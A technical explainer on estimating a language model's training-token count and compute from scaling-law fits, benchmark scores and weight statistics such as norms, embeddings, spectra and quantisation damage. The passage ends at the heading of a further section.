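DeepSeek-V3 looks almost exactly compute-optimal when judged by its total parameters and 20 times overtrained when judged by its active parameters. Neither comparison is well founded, because Hoffmann's team derived the compute-optimal ratio from dense models. Active parameters determine the compute per token, but inactive ones also matter, since they let the model store more than a dense model with the same compute per token. An earlier study of mixture-of-experts scaling, by Clark and colleagues (2022), trained every model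 on the same number of tokens, as Hoffmann's team noted, so it could not show how the best number of tokens changes with model size.

Multiplying DeepSeek-V3's total parameters by 20 gives 13.4 trillion tokens, which is close to the true figure. The match is a coincidence, since the same calculation gives only 11 trillion for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a quarter of what DeepSeek reports. When a developer publishes no token count, such a guess is hard to check. For xAI's Grok-1, Epoch AI lists 6.2 trillion tokens, or 20 per total parameter, and marks the figure as speculative. The tracker lists Grok-1's token count as undisclosed.

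### Is there an upper limit?

The parameter count does not set a known maximum for D, because models can keep improving at very high ratios of tokens to parameters. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models with between 10 and 10,000 tokens per parameter. The loss was still falling at 10,000 in a model with 150 million parameters, the only size they tested at that ratio, and at up to 1,000 in a somewhat larger one. Each further improvement took far more tokens than the last, and more than scaling laws fitted to shorter runs predict.

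Gadre and colleagues found that the loss of overtrained models is also predictable. They trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three datasets, with up to 640 tokens per parameter. They used five small runs to predict the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens to within 0.7%, although that model took 300 times as much compute as the five runs combined. Overtrained models had a higher loss than compute-optimal ones with the same compute, but additional compute reduced the loss at about the same rate, with no sign of a limit in the range they tested.

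A limit might instead appear after pretraining. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, to follow instructions. Later checkpoints were always better before fine-tuning, but afterward the checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens did up to 3% worse on an instruction-following test than the one trained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% worse on ARC, a set of science questions. The decline began at around 2.5 trillion tokens, or roughly 2,500 per parameter. The team did not find it in 7-billion-parameter models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, but those had only about 430 tokens per parameter.

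To find the cause, the researchers trained models with 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens and added random noise to the finished weights. The same amount of noise did more damage the longer a model had trained. With more training, the loss after adding noise first falls, because the model improves faster than it becomes fragile, and then rises as the fragility grows faster. Fine-tuning had a similar effect. Larger changes to the weights made the loss start rising after fewer pretraining tokens, so the point at which more pretraining becomes harmful depends on the fine-tuning too.

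Research from 2026 suggests that developers can move this turning point. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, fine-tuned four one-billion-parameter models and found that higher learning rates destroyed more of their general abilities, even when the models learned the new task equally well. They attribute the fragility to lowering the learning rate during pretraining, which leaves the model in a "sharp" region, where small changes to the weights raise the loss steeply. Springer's team lowered the rate to zero in all its small runs and still found the longer ones more fragile, so the final learning rate alone can't explain the effect, though longer runs also spend more steps at low rates. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports less damage when developers switch gradually from pretraining to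 fine-tuning, or keep mixing in some pretraining data.

Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, used sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) during pretraining, which looks for a solution where the loss stays low when the weights change slightly. For a 60-million-parameter model trained on 192 billion tokens (3,200 per parameter), fine-tuning on code raised the pretraining loss by 0.1 with SAM and by 0.5 with the standard method. SAM's advantage grew with the number of training tokens. They also used SAM for the last 50 billion tokens of training on a billion-parameter OLMo model that had already been trained on 4 trillion, and it lost 31% less of its earlier ability after fine-tuning on mathematics.

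The turning point is therefore not a reliable upper limit on D. Qwen3-8B and LFM-2.5-1.2B both have tokens-per-parameter ratios well above the 2,500 at which OLMo-1B began to decline. SAM also roughly doubles the compute per training step, so for a model trained with it throughout, the 6ND rule would give only about half the true compute, even with the correct token count.

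## Can a model's loss or benchmark scores reveal how many tokens it saw?

A model's loss falls fairly predictably as training continues, so an outsider can try to estimate the number of training tokens, D, from the measured loss. This works best near the compute-optimal ratio of tokens to parameters. For a small model trained on tens of trillions of tokens, the last doubling of the data lowers the loss by only about 0.01 nats, and differences between developers' tokenisers, data and training methods have much larger effects. Compute estimates based on benchmark scores have been off by a factor of about two on average, but that accuracy was limited to models about as efficient as those used for comparison.

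### The loss formula

In their third analysis, Hoffmann and colleagues described the final pretraining loss of all their models with one formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which is above zero because nobody can know exactly how a text will continue. The parameter term, A/N^α, is the extra loss from having only N parameters. The data term, B/D^β, is the extra loss from stopping after D tokens. The five constants have to come from experiments. The formula assumes that the model sees each token only once.

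An outsider who knows the constants can count N, measure L and solve for D:

D = [B / (L − E − A/N^α)]^(1/β)

The data term, in round brackets, is what remains of the loss after subtracting two much larger quantities, so small errors in those quantities become large errors in D.

### Two fits of the same experiments

The published constants were inaccurate. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered much of the data from a figure in Hoffmann's paper. Each dot in the figure represented a model, with its position showing the model's size and training compute and its colour showing the loss. The colour scale had only 256 shades, so they could recover each loss only to within about 0.01 nats. They recovered 245 dots, left out five with unusually high losses, and fitted the formula again.

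| Constant | Original fit | Refit | Standard error of the refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 | 0.03 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 | 124.58 |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 | 0.02 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.43 | 1,293.23 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 | 0.02 |

The two fits differ mainly because the program that fitted the constants in the original study stopped too early. It minimised the average misfit per model instead of the sum, which made its improvements small enough to fall below the program's stopping threshold. Hoffmann's team confirmed this explanation. The original study's confidence intervals were also far too narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that intervals that tight would have required about 600,000 training runs.

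Rounding caused a further error. The main text of the original paper gives β as 0.28, while comments in its source files give 0.2849. At 100 billion tokens, the rounded value makes the data term about 13% too large.

The refit also makes the third analysis consistent with the other two. At Chinchilla's scale, it gives a best ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, whereas the original constants give about 70.

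### A worked example

For a model with 8 billion parameters, the refit gives a parameter term of 0.1733 nats. After 15 trillion tokens, the data term is 0.0316, so the predicted loss is

1.8172 + 0.1733 + 0.0316 ≈ 2.022

For an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 36 trillion tokens, the formula gives a loss of 2.013 nats, of which the data term contributes 0.0229. Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B on 36 trillion. If both models had followed this formula, the extra 21 trillion tokens would have lowered the loss by less than 0.009 nats.

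Suppose an outsider measures a loss of 2.022, but the measurement or the formula could be off by 0.01 nats either way. The data term then lies between 0.0216 and 0.0416, which corresponds to about 7 to 42 trillion tokens.

The choice of constants matters even more. A loss of 2.022 implies 1.1 trillion tokens with the original unrounded constants and 1.6 trillion with the rounded ones, instead of 15 trillion. Besiroglu and colleagues also report a fit that keeps the five outliers, in which E is 1.89. Under that fit, an 8-billion-parameter model can't reach a loss below about 2.07 however long it trains, so no token count would explain the measured loss.

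The standard error of E alone, 0.03 nats, is about as large as the whole data term at 15 trillion tokens. Errors in the constants partly cancel within the range of the experiments, because a fit with a higher E tends to have smaller values for the other terms. But the experiments went up to only about 500 billion tokens, a thirtieth of 15 trillion.

Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, measured how far equally good fits can diverge outside that range. They took four published sets of training runs, including the recovered Hoffmann data and Meta's runs for Llama 3. For each set they fitted the formula in the usual way, then searched for other constants that matched the data at least as well. At 300 times the largest training compute in the data, the fits' estimates of the compute needed to reach the same loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146. Part of the difference came from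 imperfect fitting, since the usual method missed the best possible fit by 2% to 180%. But better fitting doesn't always help. In a synthetic example, the estimates from two fits within 1% of the optimum still differed 75-fold.

### Why the error grows with overtraining

The slope of the formula shows how an error in the loss carries over to D. Differentiating L with respect to D gives −β × (B/D^β)/D, so for small errors

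relative error in D ≈ error in L ÷ (β × data term)

The data term shrinks as D grows, so the same error in the loss causes a larger relative error in D. With β at 0.3658, each tenfold increase in tokens makes the relative error 2.3 times as large. The table shows exact ranges for a model with 8 billion parameters.

| Training tokens | Predicted loss | Data term | Range of D if the loss is off by 0.01 |
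|---|---|---|---|
| 160 billion | 2.157 | 0.166 | 136–190 billion |
| 1 trillion | 2.076 | 0.085 | 0.74–1.4 trillion |
| 15 trillion | 2.022 | 0.032 | 7–42 trillion |
| 36 trillion | 2.013 | 0.023 | 13–172 trillion |

The first row uses the compute-optimal ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. There the data term is nearly as large as the parameter term, because at the optimum a little more compute would reduce the loss equally whether spent on parameters or tokens. At 15 trillion tokens, the data term is only 18% of the parameter term. Above about 350 trillion tokens, the data term would be smaller than 0.01 nats, so a loss measurement with an error of 0.01 nats could give only a lower limit for D.

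The range is also lopsided. At 15 trillion tokens, an error of 0.01 in the loss can either roughly halve the estimate or nearly triple it.

The number of parameters doesn't affect the range, because the data term depends only on D. For a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens, the estimated range would also be 7 to 42 trillion tokens, which puts training compute between 3×10^24 and 1.8×10^25 FLOP. The true figure, 6.3×10^24, is below the AI Act's threshold of 10^25, but the loss could not confirm this because the estimated range extends above the threshold.

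### Why one developer's constants do not fit another's model

The example so far assumes that the model follows the refitted formula. As *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) points out, researchers usually fit scaling laws while holding everything except N and D constant. But models from different developers differ in many other ways.

The tokeniser alone can make the comparison useless. Loss is an average per token, and longer tokens are harder to predict. Llama 3's tokens of English text are about 24% longer on average than Llama 2's, so a loss of 2.022 nats per Llama 3 token is equivalent to about 1.63 per Llama 2 token. The difference of 0.4 nats is over 12 times the data term at 15 trillion tokens. An outsider can convert the loss to a figure per character, but to keep the error within 0.01 nats, the conversion must be accurate to 0.5% for the tokeniser and text used to fit the original constants.

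The test text matters for the same reason. Hoffmann and colleagues measured Chinchilla's loss on different parts of the Pile, a public collection of texts, and found that it ranged from 0.34 bits per byte on GitHub code to 1.11 on mathematics problems. Developers fit their constants to their own data, which outsiders don't have, and a public substitute has a different E.

The training text can also change how quickly the loss falls. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) predicts β, the exponent of the data term, from two properties of the text: how much easier the next token becomes to predict with more context, and how fast the correlation between tokens fades with distance. Its tests used models trained on simple stories and on Wikipedia articles. If the theory holds for large mixed datasets, β differs between developers. *Neural Scaling Universality*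 (2026) assumes instead that the exponents are fixed, and fits only E and the sizes of the two terms. Even then, an outsider would need new values of those three constants for each developer.

E is particularly hard to determine. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) fits a related formula with training steps and batch size in place of D, and several of its fits put E near zero. Adding a penalty raised E to 0.729 but barely changed the other results, such as the best batch size. That uncertainty is acceptable when planning a training run, but not when solving for D, which requires subtracting E from the loss.

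Better architecture lowers a model's loss, as extra data does. Suppose a new design makes each parameter as useful as 1.2 parameters were in Hoffmann's models. For an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens, this lowers the loss by 0.011 nats. An outsider who used the old constants would attribute the improvement to more training and estimate 46 trillion tokens.

The training method also affects the loss. Hoffmann and colleagues found that models trained with AdamW, a variant of Adam that also shrinks the weights slightly at each step, did better than models trained with Adam. Their constants apply to a schedule in which the learning rate falls tenfold over roughly the length of the run. A developer who lowers the rate to zero, or keeps it constant for most of the run, reaches a different loss with the same number of tokens. The formula also doesn't cover models trained on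 a teacher model's outputs, because it describes learning from ordinary text.

Finally, the formula predicts the loss at the end of pretraining, but many developers publish a post-trained version, sometimes without the pretrained one. Post-training can raise the loss on ordinary text considerably. In the fine-tuning experiment by Watts and colleagues, the loss rose by 0.5 nats, about 16 times the data term in the 15-trillion-token example.

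In theory, an outsider could fit new constants using a series of small training runs that imitate the developer's method, though they would also have to imitate the private data. There is little agreement on how many runs this takes. According to *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of scaling-law research, most studies that report the number of data points used fewer than 50, and researchers have not agreed on how many orders of magnitude a scaling law can extrapolate across.

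### What checkpoints, sibling models and loss curves add

Additional files from the same developer remove some of these problems, because the tokeniser, architecture and often the data are the same.

**Checkpoints.** For one model, E and the parameter term are constant, so they form a single unknown floor. Three intermediate checkpoints with known token counts are enough to solve for the floor, B and β. The outsider can then estimate D for the final model from its loss. But lowering the learning rate towards the end of the run reduces the loss by more than the extra tokens would at a constant rate. If the final drop is 0.01 nats larger than the earlier checkpoints imply, a model trained on 15 trillion tokens will appear to have been trained on 42 trillion.

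Checkpoints without token counts are much less useful. Suppose an outsider knows only what fraction x of the run each one represents. At a constant learning rate, the formula becomes

L(x) = floor + (B/D^β) × x^(−β)

The losses determine the floor, β and B/D^β, but not B or D separately, because a model with a larger B and more tokens would produce the same losses.

**Sibling models.** Some developers publish token counts for only some members of a model family. If two siblings have the same number of parameters and the same training method, subtracting their losses cancels E and the parameter term. For example, if an 8-billion-parameter model is known to have been trained on 15 trillion tokens and its sibling's undisclosed count is 36 trillion, the refit predicts a loss difference of 0.0087 nats. Measuring that difference to within 0.003 nats narrows the sibling's D to between 26 and 53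 trillion, provided B and β are right.

Fitting all the constants from siblings requires the right mixture of models. If every sibling was trained on the same number of tokens, as in the Llama 2 family, the data term is the same for all of them and can't be distinguished from E. A family with a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters has a related problem, which Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, analyse in detail. If D = kN and the exponents α and β are equal, the formula reduces to

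L = E + (A + B/k^α)/N^α

Only the sum in brackets affects the loss, so many combinations of A and B fit equally well. In practice the exponents differ slightly, but they are close enough that the constants remain very uncertain.

Kricheli and colleagues trained about 1,900 models with 5 to 77 million parameters on five collections of text. In 97.3% of comparisons, laws fitted to varied combinations of N and D predicted the losses of other models better than laws fitted to a fixed set of ratios. They also checked the designs of 24 published scaling studies, and 13 failed their test for separating the two terms, most of them narrowly.

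The number and size of the sibling models also matter. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (2024) compares how accurately scaling laws predict the largest model in a family, depending on how many smaller models were used in the fit, how large the largest of them was and how much of each training run was included. According to Kricheli and colleagues, the same project fitted more than 1,000 laws to 485 published models, and its results were sensitive to which training runs it used.

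Some researchers use a related model's token count instead of estimating one from the loss. For a chart of training compute, *Limite 1B* (2026) assumes that Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models were trained on 36 trillion tokens, the number reported for the earlier Qwen3. It marks the estimate as an assumption and adds arrows to show the larger budgets that statements about the model family might imply.

A published loss curve normally has steps or tokens on its horizontal axis. You can read D directly from a token axis, but you also need the batch size to calculate it from steps. Two 2025 studies suggest that the curve's shape could be informative even without the axis.

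Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, rescaled the loss curves of models of different sizes. They replaced tokens with the fraction of the run completed, subtracted E from the loss, and divided the result by its final value. For compute-optimal models, the curves then fell on top of each other, or "collapsed". When the learning rate decayed to zero, the curves of different models differed less in the later part of training than those of repeated runs of one model. The tests closest to language modeling used transformers with about 10 to 80 million parameters, trained on chess games and on images converted to tokens.

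The loss formula explains the collapse. At a constant learning rate, the rescaled curve is

(r × x^(−β) + 1)/(r + 1)

where r is the data term divided by the parameter term at the end of the run. Compute-optimal models of all sizes have the same r, so they have the same curve. When Qiu and colleagues increased the number of tokens faster than the optimum as their chess models grew, r changed with size and the curves separated.

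In *Scaling with Collapse*, Shane Bergsma and colleagues at the chip maker Cerebras extended this to language models with up to 3.9 billion parameters and to tokens-per-parameter ratios other than the optimal one. They found that the curve's shape depends on the learning-rate schedule, the tokens-per-parameter ratio, and a quantity they call the AdamW timescale. With more tokens per parameter, the curve drops earlier and stays flat for longer. Models with 111 million and 3.3 billion parameters had nearly the same curve when all three factors matched. The Llama 2 curves did not collapse onto one another because the tokens-per-parameter ratio varied with model size.

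The timescale is roughly the share of the run over which the optimiser averages its updates to the weights:

timescale = batch size ÷ (learning rate × weight decay × D)

Weight decay is the setting for how strongly AdamW shrinks the weights. The token count, D, influences the shape of the loss curve in two ways, through the timescale and through the ratio of tokens to parameters. An outsider who knew the schedule, batch size and other settings could train small models with several candidate ratios and check which one's loss curve matched. Bergsma's team, who already knew D, used a similar procedure to predict a large run's final loss by aligning the first part of the run with a small model's curve. The predictions were good enough to choose a nearly optimal setting after 30% of training in one test and 10% in another.

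Recovering D this way would require very precise curves. Under the refit, with a constant learning rate, the second half of training lowers an 8-billion-parameter model's loss by 0.0091 nats in a 15-trillion-token run and by 0.0066 nats in a 36-trillion-token run. Other causes can easily produce a difference of 0.0025 nats. In one of the Cerebras runs, a numerical fault made the loss depart from its expected curve about 60% of the way through. In larger models trained on 234 tokens per parameter, the loss on the training data, but not on other text, fell below the expected curve late in the run.

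### Estimating compute from benchmark scores

Benchmarks avoid the tokeniser problem because they measure the share of questions a model answers correctly. Epoch AI uses them when a developer has published too little for any other estimate. The method estimates training compute directly, and for an open-weight dense model an outsider can divide that estimate by 6N to get D.

Epoch AI collects scores on benchmarks such as MMLU and GPQA for models with known training compute. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute. It then finds the compute at which each curve reaches the score of the model whose compute is unknown, and takes the median across benchmarks. Where possible, it combines the result with information about the developer's chips.

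To test the method, Epoch AI left out models with known compute, one model or one family at a time, and estimated their compute from the others.

| Model left out | Known compute (FLOP) | Estimate (FLOP) | Estimate ÷ known |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0×10^24 | 4.6×10^24 | 4.6 |
| Qwen2 | 3.0×10^24 | 3.4×10^24 | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.9×10^24 | 1.5×10^25 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8×10^25 | 2.6×10^25 | 0.7 |
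| Llama 3 family: 8B | 7.2×10^23 | 3.5×10^23 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3 family: 70B | 6.3×10^24 | 2.0×10^25 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3 family: 405B | 3.8×10^25 | 4.6×10^25 | 1.2 |

The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. That is accurate enough to tell 10^24 FLOP from 10^26, but less useful near a legal threshold. The method placed Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 70B above 10^25 FLOP, though both were below it. The estimates imply 7 trillion training tokens for Llama 8B and 48 trillion for Llama 70B, but Meta trained both on about 15 trillion.

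Small differences in score correspond to large differences in compute. Denain (2025), in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, found that scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, rise by about 12 percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, a 5-point difference in score changes the compute estimate by a factor of 2.6. Below 10^24 FLOP, most models barely beat random guessing, so the score contains almost no information about compute. Scores near the maximum are also less informative. An S-shaped curve is only about a fifth as steep at 95% correct as at 50%, so the same error in the score has about five times the effect on the estimated logarithm of compute.

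### Why scores measure capability and not FLOP

The method assumes that the unknown model used compute about as efficiently as the comparison models did. Epoch AI expected the models it was studying, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to be more efficient than the Llama 3 family, so it compared them only with models at least as efficient as Llama 3.

Efficiency changes quickly. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale. They modelled capability as

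capability = k × ln(compute) + b

where k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the training method and data. Their central estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. If the comparison models are a year older than the unknown model, its compute would therefore come out about six times too high. For this reason, Epoch AI did not apply the method to Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro, which came out later than the other models it was estimating.

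The sixfold figure is uncertain, and Ho and colleagues give a range from no improvement to 50-fold. Most of the uncertainty comes from k, which they could estimate for only three Llama families. It was 0.20 for Llama 2 and 0.12 for Llama 3.1. A capability gap of 0.3 units would correspond to 4.5 times as much compute using the Llama 2 value and 12 times as much using the Llama 3.1 value, so an outsider can't correct for efficiency with much confidence.

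Data selection can have a similar effect within a much narrower group of models. The small Celerity models in *Scaling with Collapse* matched the accuracy of BTLM, an older 3-billion-parameter model, with 75% less training compute. Bergsma's team point out that late in pretraining, most developers now include training questions from benchmarks, or high-quality mathematics, code and instructions. This raises scores far more than the added FLOP alone would suggest. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their efficiency estimates because other models' compute may have contributed to the distilled models' scores.

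The method is harder to apply to reasoning models because they use extra compute when they answer, so a higher score may come from longer answers instead of longer training. Epoch AI does not use the method for these models.

Overtraining causes an error in the opposite direction. By the refitted loss formula, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens reaches the same loss as a compute-optimal model with 34 billion parameters and 640 billion tokens. The smaller model takes 7.2×10^23 FLOP to train, and the larger one takes 1.3×10^23. If the developer continues training the smaller model to 36 trillion tokens, its training compute rises 2.4-fold, but the compute a compute-optimal model would need to match its loss rises by 27%. If benchmark scores follow the loss, they will change little with the additional training.

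In a comparison of Chinese and other models, Epoch AI estimated the compute of 11 models from their benchmark scores but kept the figures out of its main dataset because they were more speculative than the rest. Epoch AI also warns in its documentation against using such figures to study how performance depends on compute, because the method already assumes that relationship.

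## Do the weights record how long the model trained or how often data was repeated?

Training changes the weights at every step, so researchers have looked for traces of a run's length in the weight values. Several statistics of the weights change with the number of training tokens, D, but they also depend on settings such as the learning rate, and some stop changing long before a modern run ends. As of December 2026, no published method has produced a confirmed token count for a large model with an undisclosed training history. Repeated data adds another difficulty because a second pass over the same text takes as much compute as the first and lowers the loss almost as much as new text would.

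### Why weight norms stop growing

The norm of a list of weights is the square root of the sum of their squares. Much of each training update is noise, and a sum of random steps tends to grow with the square root of the number of steps. If nothing limited the weights' growth, their norm would give a rough estimate of how long the model trained.

AdamW, the usual optimiser, does hold them back. At each step it shrinks every weight by a fraction equal to the learning rate (η) times the weight decay (λ). Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2023), in *Rotational Equilibrium*, calculate the effect on a list of C weights:

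new norm² ≈ old norm² × (1 − 2ηλ) + η²C

Weight decay removes a fixed share of the squared norm, and the update adds a fixed amount. When the two cancel, the norm settles at

√(ηC / 2λ)

D does not appear in this expression. Quadrupling the learning rate doubles the settled norm, however long the run lasts. Kosson and colleagues derived the result for updates that are pure noise, but report that it also predicts well how real networks behave.

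The norm settles early in a long run. Suppose a developer uses a constant learning rate of 0.0001, batches of 16 million tokens and a weight decay of 0.1, which *Straight to Zero* (2025) describes as typical. The gap between the squared norm and its settled value then shrinks by a factor of e (about 2.7) every 50,000 steps, or 0.8 trillion tokens. After 15 trillion tokens, the gap is over 100 million times smaller than at the start, so runs of 15 trillion and 36 trillion tokens would end with practically the same norm.

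The direct contribution of early updates fades too. *How to set AdamW's weight decay* (Wang and Aitchison, 2024) shows that AdamW's weights are a moving average of past updates, and that each update's share falls by a factor of e every 1/(ηλ) steps. Bergsma's team used this timescale to compare loss curves. In the example it is 1.6 trillion tokens, so by the end of a 15-trillion-token run the first updates have less than a thousandth of the influence of the last ones. The model can still remember what it learned from the early text, because later updates can preserve it.

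When developers lower the learning rate towards the end of a run, the weight norm drifts towards a lower level. Training may stop before the norm reaches that level, so its final value partly reflects the end of the schedule. An outsider could measure gradients instead, but they have the same limitation. *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training* (2025) shows that the ratio of gradient norm to weight norm settles at √(2λ/η), which depends only on the weight decay λ and the learning rate η.

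Wang and Aitchison's work suggests an indirect route to D. They found that the best averaging period is a roughly constant share of the dataset, so a developer who followed this rule would choose settings that reflect the amount of data. But the language model they tested had only 124 million parameters, and a developer who keeps the weight decay at 0.1 for every run isn't following the rule. The norm also gives only the ratio of η to λ, while the averaging period depends on their product.

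### Embeddings of rare and unused tokens

Training normally updates a token's row in the embedding matrix only when the token occurs in the training text. Land and Bartolo used this to find tokens that almost never occurred in a model's training text. Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?*, tried to estimate how often certain tokens occurred in training.

Zhang and colleagues studied the 256 tokens that each represent a single byte. Half of these mostly stand for ordinary characters such as digits and punctuation. The other half, the "high bytes", appear when the tokeniser has to split up a character that has no token of its own, such as a rare Chinese character. They counted ordinary tokens in 540 megabytes of public text, plotted each token's frequency against the norm of its embedding, and used the curve to estimate the frequencies of the high bytes.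 They then compared these estimates with frequencies estimated directly from the text.

The method correctly identified tokens the model never saw in training. In all four models, 13 high bytes had far smaller norms than trained tokens, and these were exactly the 13 that can't occur in valid text. For the other high bytes, the typical frequency estimate was about 10% too low for MiniMax-M3.1-Flash and too low by a factor of four for Qwen3.8-27B, but too low by a factor of 50 to 60 for Qwen3.5-9B and MiniCPM5-2B. In the last two models, the norm rises with frequency up to a point and then falls, so one norm can correspond to two very different frequencies.

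As with the tokeniser's merge list, even a perfect reading would give only shares of the text, not amounts. Alibaba has not disclosed how many tokens Qwen3.8 was trained on, so to convert shares into counts, Zhang and colleagues assumed a total of 36 trillion, the figure reported for Qwen3.

The unused rows of the embedding matrix might come closer to being a clock. Developers often pad the vocabulary to a convenient size, and the extra rows never receive an update from the training text. If weight decay applies to them, they only shrink:

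final norm ≈ starting norm × e^(−λ × sum of the learning rates at all steps)

Zhang and colleagues mention this shrinkage as a possibility but don't use it to measure a run's length. Doing so would require knowing the starting standard deviation, the weight decay and the average learning rate. Qwen3.8-27B, for example, has 243 padding rows of 5,120 numbers, with a median norm of 0.2277. If the numbers started with a standard deviation of 0.02, the norm started at about 1.43. By a rough calculation, shrinking to 0.2277 would then take about 184,000 steps with a weight decay of 0.1 and an average learning rate of 0.0001. With a starting standard deviation of 0.006, it would take about 63,000. If the developer exempted the embeddings from weight decay, the rows never shrank and contain no information about the run's length.

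An outsider would still need the batch size to convert steps into tokens. The rows may also be missing or altered. MiniMax-M3.1-Flash has only three of them, and the embeddings of MiniCPM5-2B's reserved tokens are all zero.

### The spectrum of a weight matrix

Training also changes the pattern of numbers within a matrix. A matrix's singular values measure how strongly it stretches its input in different directions. For a large matrix of independent random numbers, theory predicts a distribution with a sharp upper edge. Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney (2018), in *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks*, found that training first pushes a few values beyond this edge and can eventually produce a long tail. They describe the tail of the squared singular values with a power law:

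density ∝ x^(−α)

A smaller α means a heavier tail. In large, well-trained networks, α was mostly between 2 and 6.

The α values of a model's layers can help distinguish a poorly trained model from a well-trained one. In a later comparison of published models, Martin, Peng and Mahoney found more layers with an unusually high α in OpenAI's first GPT than in GPT-2, which was trained on much more data. But GPT-2 also had a newer design, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of data.

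Martin and Mahoney's experiments show why α is a poor measure of training length. In a small image network, they produced the whole range of spectra, from nearly random to heavy-tailed, just by changing the batch size. Smaller batches gave heavier tails, so a heavy tail that looks like the result of a long run could instead come from small batches. Martin and Mahoney use the spectrum to judge a model's quality, and give no formula for converting α into tokens.

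### Damage from rounding the weights

Users often round a model's weights to 3 or 4 bits each to save memory. This is called quantisation, and it raises the loss. Ouyang and colleagues (2024), in *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs*, found that the increase is larger for models trained on more tokens. They quantised checkpoints of six Pythia models, an open family, with 160 million to 12 billion parameters and up to 206 billion training tokens. Their more than 1,500 quantised checkpoints fit the formula

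added loss = 0.017 × D^0.5251 / (N^0.2261 × P^5.4967)

where P is the number of bits per weight. Four times as many tokens roughly double the damage. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that weights change a lot early in training, so the model has to tolerate such changes. Late in training they move very little, and rounding pushes them outside the range of their recent movements.

They propose using the damage to judge how thoroughly a model has been trained, since almost no damage suggests an undertrained model. An outsider who knows N could also solve the formula for D. This looks much more promising than using the ordinary loss, because the signal grows with D instead of shrinking. For an 8-billion-parameter model rounded to 4 bits, the formula predicts an added loss of 0.40 nats after 15 trillion tokens and 0.63 after 36 trillion. That difference of 0.23 nats is more than 25 times the expected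 difference in ordinary loss, which is 0.009 nats. A 10% error in the measured damage would change the estimate of D by only about 20%.

These predictions extend the formula to over 70 times the longest training run it was based on. Ouyang and colleagues' formula implies that rounding a 70-billion-parameter model to 4 bits raises its loss by 0.2 nats once it has trained on about 10 trillion tokens, but their table of predictions gives 17 trillion. They also warn that training in several stages, as most developers now do, may change the result significantly.

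Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, found nearly the same dependence on tokens in a separate set of models. They trained models with 30 to 220 million parameters on 1.5 to 26 billion tokens, then quantised them.

| | Ouyang and colleagues | Kumar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent for training tokens | 0.525 | 0.507 |
| Exponent for parameters | 0.226 | 0.344 |
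| Longest training run in the fit | 206 billion tokens | 26 billion tokens |

The agreement on tokens is encouraging, but Kumar and colleagues say their constants are unlikely to be useful elsewhere, because such values depend heavily on the architecture and dataset.

A more fundamental objection is that a late checkpoint has seen more tokens but usually also has a lower learning rate, and either could make it more easily damaged by quantisation. Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, separated the two using models trained at a constant learning rate for most of the run. For SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion parameters, quantisation damage rose early in training, then stayed fairly constant for about 10 trillion tokens and rose sharply only when the developers began to lower the learning rate.

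The team then trained a model with 160 million parameters on up to 100 billion tokens, lowering the learning rate at different points. The models trained on about 10 billion and 100 billion tokens had comparable damage. Solving a formula of Ouyang's type for D would have given similar answers for all of them.

Training length does seem to matter in some small models. When Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues repeated part of Kumar's work with a mostly constant learning rate, damage still grew with the number of tokens at 70 million parameters, but more slowly, and it didn't grow at 160 million. Kumar's team had also tried decreasing the learning rate linearly and still found growth in a 30-million-parameter model. The noise experiments by Springer's team also suggest that training length matters, since the learning rate fell to zero in every run. The learning-rate schedule therefore doesn't fully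 explain the effect of training length, but it can easily hide it.

Other training choices also affect how much damage rounding does. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues found less damage when developers used higher peak learning rates or averaged several sets of weights. In SmolLM3, training on longer texts reduced the damage, further training on reasoning increased it, and later fine-tuning reduced it again. If such choices doubled the damage, the estimate of D from Ouyang's formula would nearly quadruple. The gauge also fails when the developer has already adapted the weights to 4 bits, as DeepSeek did with the experts of DeepSeek-V4, because rounding them to that format again does little or no damage.

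### Why fine-tuning datasets are easier to measure

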